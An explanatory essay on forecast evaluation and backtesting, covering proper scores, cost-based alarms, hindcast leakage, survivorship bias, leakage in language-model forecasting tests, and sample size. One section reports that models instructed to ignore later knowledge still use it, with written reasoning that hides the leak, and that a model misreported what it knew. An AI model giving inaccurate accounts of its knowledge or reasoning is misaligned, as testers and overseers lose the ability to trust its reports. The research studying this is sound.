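People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters this way can make the best possible forecaster look worse than one who always predicts disaster.

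They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The outcomes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecaster knew the predictable part and gave it as the forecast. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5. The researchers then compared the forecasters' average errors on all outcomes and on roughly the highest 5 per cent.

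| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes are usually partly due to luck that nobody could have foreseen. When the outcome was 2, the best possible forecast averaged only about 0.67, while the extremist's averaged about 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

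Proper scores do not solve the problem if the tester has selected cases by their outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues applied the logarithmic score to forecasters' full probability distributions, the extremist also scored best on the highest outcomes. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, which is rare for disasters.

A backtest can repeat this mistake. A researcher who tests a method only on past financial crises, or only on years when AI made surprising leaps, will favour methods that always predict crises or leaps. The simplest remedy is to score every case, including those where nothing unusual happened. If the researcher wants to look at extremes separately, they should group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For example, they can take every case in which the method gave a crisis a high probability and check how often one followed.

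Another remedy is a score that emphasises extreme values but still uses every case. The tester chooses a set of thresholds that matter, such as all temperatures above 35 degrees. For each threshold, the tester calculates the Brier score of the stated probability that the outcome would stay at or below it, and then adds up the results. In symbols, the score is

∫ w(z)[F(z) − o(z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the stated probability of an outcome no higher than z, o(z) is 1 if the outcome was no higher than z and 0 otherwise, and w(z) is the weight on that threshold. A forecaster who always predicts extremes is now penalised whenever nothing extreme happens. With all the weight on values above 1.64, the best possible forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, and lower is better.

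A forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost the same as the best possible forecaster. Lerch and colleagues also found that statistical tests with the ordinary logarithmic score often detected the better forecast more reliably than tests with weighted scores, so a tester who cares about extremes doesn't always need a special score. However, one of the competing forecasts in those simulations was exactly right, which favours the logarithmic score in theory, and the result may not hold when every model is somewhat wrong.

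Multiplying an ordinary score's penalty whenever the event happens makes the score improper. Suppose a tester multiplies the Brier score by 10 when a disaster occurs, and a forecaster believes the probability of a disaster is 10 per cent. The forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 53 per cent.

### Letting costs decide

Unequal costs should instead affect the decision to raise an alarm. Murphy credits this idea to Nichols, who argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast. If M is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct alarm, and F is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with a correct negative, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above

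F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, people should act at any probability above about 5 per cent. Most of their alarms may then be false even though no one has made a mistake.

Evaluators can use the same costs to score yes-or-no forecasts. The table below compares Finley's forecasts with never raising an alarm and with always raising one, with the cost of one false alarm set to 1.

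| Cost of a miss | Finley's forecasts | Never an alarm | Always an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 | 2,752 |
| 54 | 1,314 | 2,754 | 2,752 |
| 200 | 4,672 | 10,200 | 2,752 |

Finley's forecasts led to the least total harm if a miss was between about 2.6 and 117 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that range, people would have done better to ignore tornadoes, and above it, to take precautions all the time. Gilbert's objection that Finley did worse than someone who never forecast a tornado is therefore correct only if a miss was less than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

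The table also shows that Finley's Peirce score of 0.52 measures the value of his forecasts to someone for whom a miss is 54 times as bad as a false alarm. For that person, the forecasts remove about 52 per cent of the harm of doing without them. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, they remove 41 per cent.

These costs differ from user to user and can be hard to estimate. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, recommend monitoring how customers use forecasts as well as how good the forecasts are. Even the cost of a false alarm is uncertain. *False alarms and close calls* questions the common assumption that false alarms make the public less willing to respond next time.

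For this reason, forecasters should usually give probabilities, which testers can judge with a proper score, and let users choose their own thresholds. If a method can only say yes or no, the tester should publish all four numbers in its table so that readers can decide how much weight to give misses and false alarms. Anyone who picks a winner using a single relative weight should choose that weight before seeing the results, because Finley's forecasts, constant alarms and no alarms are each the best under some weight.

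## How does later knowledge get into a test on the past?

A hindcast can show skill that no real forecast could have achieved. Climate scientists call this artificial skill. Its usual cause is leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin enters the prediction. Leakage is rarely deliberate. In El Niño hindcasts, it comes from a routine step that official guidelines recommend.

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and disturbs the weather far beyond it, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. To predict them, forecasters start a climate model from the observed state of the ocean and run it for up to a year. The model begins close to the real temperatures but drifts over the following months towards its own climate, which may be too warm or too cold. In a step called bias correction, forecasters estimate the model's usual error for each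 calendar month and lead time, then subtract it.

In *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of years used for the correction matters. They scored nine climate models on 1999–2016. Their "fair" method estimated each model's average error from 1982–1998 only. Their "unfair" method, which is common in published assessments, estimated it from 1999–2016, the same years being scored. A forecaster in 2000 could not have known each model's average error over the next 16 years.

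Suppose a model ran 1 degree too warm before 1999 and 2 degrees too warm afterwards. A fair correction uses only the earlier error, so it subtracts 1 degree and leaves the later forecasts 1 degree too warm. Subtracting 2 degrees would remove their average error, but it would be unfair because it relies on the later results.

The invented benchmark from the first section shows the same effect. A forecast of no change was always too low, so a researcher might add the average yearly gain to it. Averaging only the gains up to each forecast origin gives the trend rule, but the forecasts look better if the researcher uses the average gain over the five test years, which was 8.8 points.

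| Year | Outcome | No change | Fair correction (the trend rule) | Unfair correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 30 | 40 | 38.8 |
| 2022 | 50 | 37 | 46 | 45.8 |
| 2023 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2024 | 70 | 55 | 64 | 63.8 |
| 2025 | 74 | 70 | 80 | 78.8 |
| Mean error | | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The advantage is small here because the average gain changed little. It was 10 points a year up to 2020 and 8.8 points a year afterwards. Hindsight gives a larger advantage when conditions change more.

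In the El Niño study, at a lead time of six months, the unfair versions of four of the nine models came closer to the observed temperature than the fair versions in about 80 per cent of comparisons. For one of these models, the fair forecasts were about 1 degree too warm on average, a serious error because forecasters declare an El Niño at 0.5 degrees above normal. The unfair method had little advantage in the first month or so, because the models had not yet had time to drift.

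Some models gain far more than others from the hindsight in the unfair correction, because models differ in how much their errors change over time. Some researchers nevertheless defend this correction on the grounds that it treats every model alike. Risbey and colleagues found that two models ranked among the most skilful with the unfair correction and among the least skilful with the fair one. With the fair correction, the climate models were generally no better than a simple regression on past temperatures.

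Testers often try to fix this by leaving out the year of the forecast, and perhaps some years around it, when they estimate the model's usual error. The World Meteorological Organization's guidelines describe a version of this as best practice. Risbey and colleagues tried leaving out one, three, five and seven years, and even the widest gap made almost no difference. The remaining years still came from the test period, so they reflected how the model's error had changed. In the example of the model that became 2 degrees too warm, every later year has the same error, so leaving some of them out doesn't change their 2-degree average.

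The unfair method is useful for showing how well a model might forecast if its developers could remove its bias. But people who rely on forecasts need to know how good the real ones are. Much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts to Australian farmers is based on hindcasts with unfair corrections, so farmers may find real forecasts worse than they expected.

Even a fair correction can give a misleading result. Between 1999 and 2016 the models tended to drift too warm, which happened to help them beat the regression at predicting the start of an El Niño. When the researchers swapped the two periods, the models drifted too cold and lost that advantage. There were only about half a dozen such forecasts to score, so a drift that helped by chance could easily be mistaken for skill.

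### Revised data and vanished firms

In economics and finance, the records often contain later knowledge because companies restate their accounts, governments revise their statistics, and a database may keep only the newest version. In 2002 the American energy company Enron drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025).

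The first section's rule counts a share as cheap if the company's price is less than ten times its earnings. A company priced at $900 million that reports earnings of $100 million therefore qualifies. If it later admits that it earned only $60 million, its price in the revised record will be 15 times earnings, and a backtest using that record will leave it out. Investors following the rule at the time would have bought the share and probably lost money when the company admitted the error.

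To prevent this, a database has to store each version of a figure with its publication date, so that the tester can give the method the version available at the forecast origin. AI benchmark scores need the same treatment, because the people who run a benchmark may correct faulty problems and rescore old models, and a forecaster at the time would not have seen the new scores.

Records can also leave out whole companies. Suppose an investor puts the same amount into each of 100 companies, and over the next year 90 of them rise by 10 per cent while 10 go bankrupt and become worthless. The investor loses 1 per cent. If the database lists only companies that still exist, a backtest will show a gain of 10 per cent. This error is called survivorship bias. To avoid it, a backtest needs a list of the companies that existed at the forecast origin, including those that later failed.

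Survivorship can also affect the choice of forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Newspapers soon stop covering it, so someone who writes questions from later news is unlikely to ask about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Questions that give away the answer

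Many AI forecasting systems use a language model to search for articles about a question and then state a probability. Backtests of these systems have all the problems above and several new ones. For example, the model may be able to infer the answer from the fact that someone is asking the question.

In 2021, a forecaster could sensibly have been asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester running a backtest in 2025 can already have the answer only if she has died. A model that knows the tester has the answer can therefore deduce that it is no, without knowing anything about her health.

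Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have been settled so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8 per cent of the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10 per cent of a dataset by Tao and colleagues. Testers can avoid the flaw by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test, though this leaves fewer questions.

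Questions that researchers write from later news reports are harder to repair, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of asking this beforehand, so the detail alone suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the questions in that dataset are too specific to have been asked in advance, though they admit that this judgement is subjective.

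For more objective evidence, they also trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the dataset and tested it on later questions without giving it any articles. On questions with four possible answers, it chose the right one up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A weak model with no information about the events could hardly have foreseen them, so it had probably learned to spot clues in the wording. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same kind of model was right only 55 and 59 per cent of the time.

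### Searching yesterday's web with today's search engine

Testers often let a model search the web but limit the results to pages dated before the forecast origin. This works badly because websites update old articles without changing the date, and an old page may have a sidebar of current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

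*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date limit on 393 questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. For 71 per cent of the questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the limit. For 41 and 55 per cent respectively, a page gave the answer outright. Forecasts based on documents without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. With documents that leaked strongly, the score was 0.10. A researcher who did not check for leaks could have greatly overestimated the forecaster's skill.

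Removing pages that mention later events only partly solves this problem, because it can also make the test too easy. Suppose an article originally predicted the wrong outcome, and its publisher later updated it with the right one. Removing the article also removes a misleading prediction that a forecaster at the time would have read.

The choice of pages can also leak information, even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Search engines rank old pages by what matters now. A tester could use an older or simpler ranking method, but it would probably find fewer useful pages.

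### What the model remembers

A language model may know the outcome without searching for anything. To avoid this, testers rely on the training cutoff, which is the developer's stated end date for the training data.

Developers publish a model's training cutoff to warn users that the model may be out of date, and don't intend it as a guarantee for forecasting research. Some cutoffs cover only the main stage of training, while later stages use newer material. A developer's standing instructions to a chatbot can also contain recent news. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

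Paleka and colleagues looked for later knowledge in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They point out that this may not be a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. But its first answer shows why testers shouldn't rely on a model's own account of what it knows. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when a model fails to recall a fact in response to one prompt, another prompt may still bring it out.

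Training a model on old forecasting questions can also introduce a leak. A model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the preceding primary. Training on the questions in date order avoids this, but the model then reaches each question already trained on events from shortly before it, so it learns only short-range forecasting.

How much later knowledge distorts a test depends on what the model remembers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that when Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for past economic and financial figures, it often reproduced them almost exactly. Models seem to remember less about obscure events. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,760 scientific advances. One task was to choose the method behind an advance from four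 options. Models that could be tested on advances from both before and after their training cutoff scored only 3 to 6 percentage points lower on the later ones. When the models had to say whether an advance would happen, they were close to chance on both earlier and later advances. A model may be unable to recall a paper's result even if the paper was in its training data.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

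If a model could set aside its later knowledge on request, testers could test it on decades of past events. A tester might tell it to answer as if the date were 1 January 2023 and to ignore anything it had learned about later events.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to ignore later knowledge when answering 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 were settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions, whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction should have closed this gap, but it removed only 48 per cent of it. The reduction ranged from 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics to 91 per cent for business, which fits the idea that heavily reported events are the hardest for models to ignore.

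Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little further difference to their advantage on the older questions, even though over 98 per cent of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Testers therefore can't rule out a leak by reading a model's reasoning. Models specially trained in reasoning referred to later events least often in their explanations but had a larger remaining gap, 0.086 in Brier score compared with 0.064 for the others. Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when one model predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because Turkey and Hungary had ratified its membership, which they did only in March of that year.

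Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were simply harder by looking at human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. The human Brier scores were 0.232 for the older questions and 0.243 for the newer ones, a much smaller gap than the models had. They also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably included the answers, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is only one pair of models, but the reversal is hard to explain unless DeepSeek-V3.2 had memorized some of the answers.

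Better instructions may help. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions had both potential and limits, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got consistently better results with prompts based on recall. The improvement was largest on questions where the later knowledge was linked to the answer only through cause and effect. Anyone using such a prompt in a backtest should first show that it closes the gap between older and newer questions, but no prompt seems to have passed that test so far.

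### Replaying prediction markets

In *HINDCAST* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues tried to recreate what a forecaster could have read at the time. They built a fixed archive of about 18 million posts and comments from 20 sections of Reddit, covering January 2024 to January 2026. They took 216 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and set a forecast origin for each. The software showed the model only posts from before the origin. To avoid leaks through memory, the team used nine models older than the questions. Each model forecast every question with and without the archive.

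Searching the archive improved the Brier scores, where lower is better, of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B did best, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Even with the archive, three of the nine did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. The ninth model's score rose from 0.256 to 0.318, and the researchers suspect that its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

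The archive helped most on questions about sports and awards, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts. It hurt most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a particular song would top the US chart. The answer was usually no, and models without the archive mostly predicted that. Models with the archive found posts by excited fans and treated the excitement as evidence that the song would reach number one. This seems a useful finding about how models interpret evidence, and an ordinary web search might have hidden it by returning the actual chart.

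The way Ye and colleagues chose their questions is a more serious problem. They began with 3,427 markets that had ended in a clear yes or no, and kept only those where an automated check found strong evidence for the known outcome in earlier posts. A market where the posts pointed to the wrong answer had little chance of being included. Although the archive excludes later posts, the selection depended on knowing the outcomes, so nobody could have made it at the time. Searching probably helps less on ordinary questions than on the ones they kept.

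They also balanced the yes and no outcomes, although 83 per cent of the 3,427 markets had ended in no. Someone who gave every question a 17 per cent chance of yes would have a Brier score of about 0.14 on the full set but 0.35 on the balanced one (lower is better). Balancing therefore penalises forecasters for using the real base rate.

### How good are the remedies?

Frozen archives are the best way to control what a model can look up, and they work better if they are built before the outcome exists. FutureSearch's systems save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages on each question at the time of the forecast, and in later tests models can search only those pages. Nobody knows the outcome when the pages are saved, so the selection can't favour it. But these archives can't test forecasts from before collection began, and a model may miss evidence that the earlier systems failed to save. They also don't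 prevent a model from using what it remembers about the outcome from training.

To keep a model from remembering outcomes, researchers can train it only on text from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models with different yearly cutoffs and checks the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. The results changed clearly at the cutoff, as they should if the cutoffs work. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training a model on data up to 2019 and seeing whether it would predict events like COVID-19. This is the only remedy that would let researchers test language models' forecasts over many years.

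This approach still depends on correct dates for the training text, since an updated article with an old date would leak later information here too. The *DatedGPT* models are also small, so their results can show whether a model of that kind has any foresight, but are much weaker evidence of how well the strongest current models forecast.

An easier remedy is to leave a gap of some months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. Paleka and colleagues think a few months would probably be enough in practice. Starting the questions after the model's release date is safer, as long as the developer doesn't update the model or its standing instructions afterwards. But developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster, so a gap uses up much of the time available for testing. The remaining questions mostly have short lead times, and a model that is good at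 those may be bad at questions with longer ones.

Testers also need to place the gap so that the later questions begin after the model's cutoff. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, left six months between their earlier and later questions and found no sharp drop in the accuracy of four Claude models. But the later questions began on 30 June 2025, and the paper lists cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four models. Those three may have seen answers to some of the later questions as well as the earlier ones.

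The fourth model, Opus 4.1, had an estimated cutoff of March 2025, which made its test cleaner. Its Brier score improved from 0.211 on the earlier questions to 0.183 on the later ones. Two Qwen models that, according to the researchers, had seen neither set of answers improved by about as much, which suggests that the later questions were easier. Opus 4.1 showed little sign of having gained from memory on these questions. This is some evidence that leaks through memory can be small, but one model with an estimated cutoff isn't enough to establish it. Comparisons across a cutoff are always hard to interpret, because the world also changes between the two periods.

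The most reliable way to keep later knowledge out of a test is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic statistics by collecting forecasts before the official figures come out. Such a live test stops every leak of the outcome, and the wait can be short for statistics that governments publish regularly. When the wait is too long for development work, testers can use frozen archives during development and keep live tests for final claims about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also recommend live tests for final claims, although they say they have no proof that leaks have inflated any published result.

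A model can still copy human forecasts when the questions are live. People on Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds their estimate, through a search or in its training data, can match human accuracy without using any judgement. Human forecasters can look at the market too, but they have a reason to try to beat it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the market price and using that price as the reference forecast, as ForecastBench's tournament ranking does. Systems can still rank well on live questions by gambling on one event that affects many of them.

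## How many past cases are enough?

A backtest with no leakage can still mislead if it contains too few cases. In the El Niño study from the previous section, the climate models' lead over a simple regression at the start of an El Niño was based on about half a dozen cases. That lead disappeared when Risbey and colleagues swapped the correction and test periods. For La Niña, the swap had the opposite effect.

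| Test period | As an El Niño began | As a La Niña began |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2016 | Climate models did better | Climate models did no better, or slightly worse |
| 1982–1998 | About equal | Climate models did better |

A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that climate models predict El Niño well but not La Niña. The second row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. In each period, the models' drift improved their predictions of one kind of event and worsened their predictions of the other. Testing over many periods would expose such accidents, but these hindcasts go back only to 1982. The comparison also included only events that occurred, so predicting an El Niño that never came did not lower a model's score.

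### Counting wins

A simple way to compare two methods is to count how often each comes closer to the outcome. If they are equally good, each comparison is like a fair coin toss. DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, leave out ties and plot the count as a line that goes up one step when the first method wins and down one step when the second wins. After n fair tosses, the line will be within about 2√n steps of zero 95 per cent of the time.

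Exact probabilities are easy to calculate for small samples. If a fair coin toss decided which of two methods won each of six cases, the probability that one of them would win all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, where the 2 is needed because either method could be the winner. The probability that one of them would win at least five is 2 × (1 + 6)/64, or about 0.22, so a single loss is enough to make a statistically significant result unremarkable.

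| Comparisons | Wins needed for a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Impossible |
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 61 |

On the invented benchmark from the first section, the trend rule beat "no change" three times, lost once and tied once. Even five wins out of five would have given a p-value of 0.06, so this test could never have shown that the trend rule was better.

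The plot also shows when the relative performance of two methods changed. DelSole and Tippett found a clear bend around 2000 in the line for the American model CFSv2. The likely cause was new satellite data, which its developers began feeding into it in October 1998. When the researchers corrected the models using their errors from before 1999, every model they compared with CFSv2 was significantly better than it within a few years.

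Counting how often each forecasting method is closer ignores the size of the errors. A method that is usually slightly closer will come out ahead even if it is occasionally very far off, so testers should also report the average error.

### When cases are not independent

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. But an El Niño lasts for months, so a model that does well in one month will often do well in the next. DelSole and Tippett found that forecast errors were still correlated after 12 months, and that different ways of correcting for this led to different conclusions. They recommend running the test without a correction and stating that it compares the results with independent coin tosses. They argue that a winning streak is useful even if it comes from this correlation, because a method that did better yesterday will probably do better tomorrow. That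 is a good argument for someone who needs next month's forecast, but a streak is not enough to show that one method is better in general, because a single long El Niño could produce all of it.

For a general claim, the tester needs the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. If r is the correlation between each score and the next, and the correlation fades steadily at longer gaps, then the average of n scores is about as reliable as the average of

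n(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent scores. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, simulated forecasts whose scores had a correlation of 0.45. They averaged the scores in batches of 16, first in their original order and then after random resampling, which removes the correlation. The variance of the averages was 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after resampling. By that measure, 16 correlated scores were worth only about five independent ones, and the formula gives six. With batches of 32 the variances were 0.12 and 0.01, a much larger ratio, but four batches are too few to estimate it well.

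Jarman and Smith also show that testers should check for correlation in the scores, not just in the outcomes. One of their simulated systems had correlated outcomes but uncorrelated scores, and another had the reverse.

When skill is measured by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the effective sample size depends on the persistence of both series. The *effective sample size* function in climpred, a software package for climate forecasts, replaces r in the formula with the product of each series' correlation with itself one step earlier. If that correlation is 0.8 in both series, 50 years of data are equivalent to about 11 independent years.

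Forecasts with long lead times also overlap. Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models*, evaluated ten-year hindcasts launched every five years, so each shared half its period with the next. They note that about fifty years of hindcasts contain very few independent decades. Launching a hindcast every year would not increase the number of independent decades. Three-year forecasts of an AI benchmark made at the end of each year have the same problem, because consecutive forecasts share two of their three years.

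Results from neighbouring places can be correlated too. In *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues tested whether realistic starting conditions for soil and snow improved summer temperature forecasts at 6,964 points on a map. The improvement was significant at 443 of them, or 6.4 per cent, where chance alone would give about 5 per cent. If the points were independent, the probability of getting that many by chance would be about 2 in 10 million. But nearby points have similar weather, and the researchers estimate that the map contains only about 90 independent regions, so 6.4 per cent is well within the range of chance.

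Questions for AI forecasters often come in groups, such as ten questions about the same election. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much this reduces the information in a sample. As *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, explains, the tester divides the number of questions by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. For 200 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, which leaves about 36 independent questions.

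A tester can also calculate a standard error, which measures how much an average would vary between samples, directly from the grouped scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, did this for Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was about three times as large as the usual formula gave, so nine questions provided only about as much information as one independent question. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger, so testers have to measure the effect of grouping rather than assume it.

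Even this correction is unreliable with few groups, and the 200 questions above form only 20. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the correction needs about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5 per cent false positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent.

Asking a model the same question ten times still gives only one case. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the average as one score. Repetition reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which questions the tester happened to choose.

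### How many cases does a comparison need?

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. If d is the true difference between two methods' average scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference on each question, the number of independent questions needed is about

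n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d]².

An observed difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84) for the observed difference to be significant 80 per cent of the time.

If two AI systems differ by 0.01 in Brier score and s is 0.1, the test needs (2.8 × 0.1/0.01)², or about 780, independent questions. The last column below shows the number needed if the questions come in groups of ten and the differences have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

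| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Grouped questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 170 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 780 | 4,300 |
| 0.005 | 3,100 | 17,000 |

A test that is too small will usually miss a real difference and exaggerate any difference it does find. If a test has 100 independent questions, and the true difference and the standard error are both 0.01, the result will be significant only about 17 per cent of the time. To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 0.0196, so every significant result in the right direction will be about twice the true difference or more.

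*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examined whether biases in AI forecasts spread to human forecasters, had this problem. On 179 questions it found an effect of 0.023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The paper reports only 23 per cent power to detect an effect of that size and suggests that about 500 questions would give 80 per cent. That looks too low, because the standard error was 0.025 and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the study would need about 1,300.

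Climate researchers need similar numbers of cases but have far fewer. Siegert and colleagues found that, in the situations they simulated, 17 years of hindcasts, with one case per year, were too few to reliably detect improvements of less than 0.2 in the correlation between forecasts and observations. They suggest using about 40 years. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, they estimated that detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 winters.

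Testers can reduce the number of cases they need by comparing methods on the same questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in AI systems' Brier scores, and differences between systems for only 0.5 per cent. The second figure is uncertain because the study had seven systems, but a weaker system could still score better than a stronger one if it got easier questions.

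If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.875, the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table uses this case, where detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes 780 questions. If the systems answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 6,300.

When two models forecast the same past cases, the analysis also has to account for the correlation between their forecasts. Siegert and colleagues found that a climate model's correlation with observed El Niño temperatures rose from 0.78 to 0.85 when its developers ran it at a higher resolution. The two versions' forecasts had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. On the same 17 years of data, a test that took this into account gave a p-value of 0.02, while one that treated the versions as independent gave 0.29.

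For the same reason, CAWCR recommends looking at the confidence interval for the difference between two methods rather than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Even when the two scores are independent and have the same standard error, a difference is significant at the 5% level once it reaches about 2.8 times that standard error, but the separate 95% intervals overlap until it reaches about 3.9 times.

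AI researchers can use *evalci* (2026), software that calculates statistical power and accounts for questions that are hard for both models being compared. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and grouped comparisons to more than two models. Both require an estimate of how much the scores vary, which a tester can get from a small trial run.

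### Events that have never happened

If an event did not occur in any of n independent cases, its probability could still be well above zero. When the probability is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the data do not rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for large n it is about 3/n.

| Cases with no event | Highest plausible probability (exact) | 3/n |
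|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

An investment strategy that has gone 20 years without a crash could therefore still have a 14 per cent chance of one each year. Daily prices from those 20 years are not thousands of independent cases, because the conditions that lead to a crash can last for months or years. The same limit applies to kinds of AI misbehaviour that testers have never seen.

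The rule also applies to methods that have never failed. A method that predicted all six El Niños could still miss up to 39 per cent of El Niños in the long run. If it predicted five of the six, the 95 per cent interval for its hit rate would run from 36 to nearly 100 per cent.

### What can a small sample show?

A small sample can reveal large differences. In Siegert and colleagues' study, realistic starting conditions raised the correlation between forecasts and observations in north-eastern Brazil from 0.41 to 0.83. If those were the true correlations, ten years would have been enough to detect the improvement with 80 per cent power.

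A few cases can also expose overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges that should each contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time, and three of six independent outcomes fall outside them. If the ranges were right, three or more misses would happen only about 1.6 per cent of the time. It takes far more cases to show that a forecaster's 90 per cent ranges are well calibrated.

When there are only a few cases, the tester should publish all of them, with an interval for the difference. On the invented benchmark, the trend rule's errors were smaller than those of "no change" by 4, 9, 0, 9 and −2 points, an average of 4. Even if these five differences are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from −2 to 10. The trend rule's skill is 0.45 on all five forecasts, but ranges from 0.35 to 0.55 when one forecast at a time is left out. An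 honest report would give the skill as "0.45, from five forecasts" and would not claim that "the trend rule removes 45 per cent of the error".

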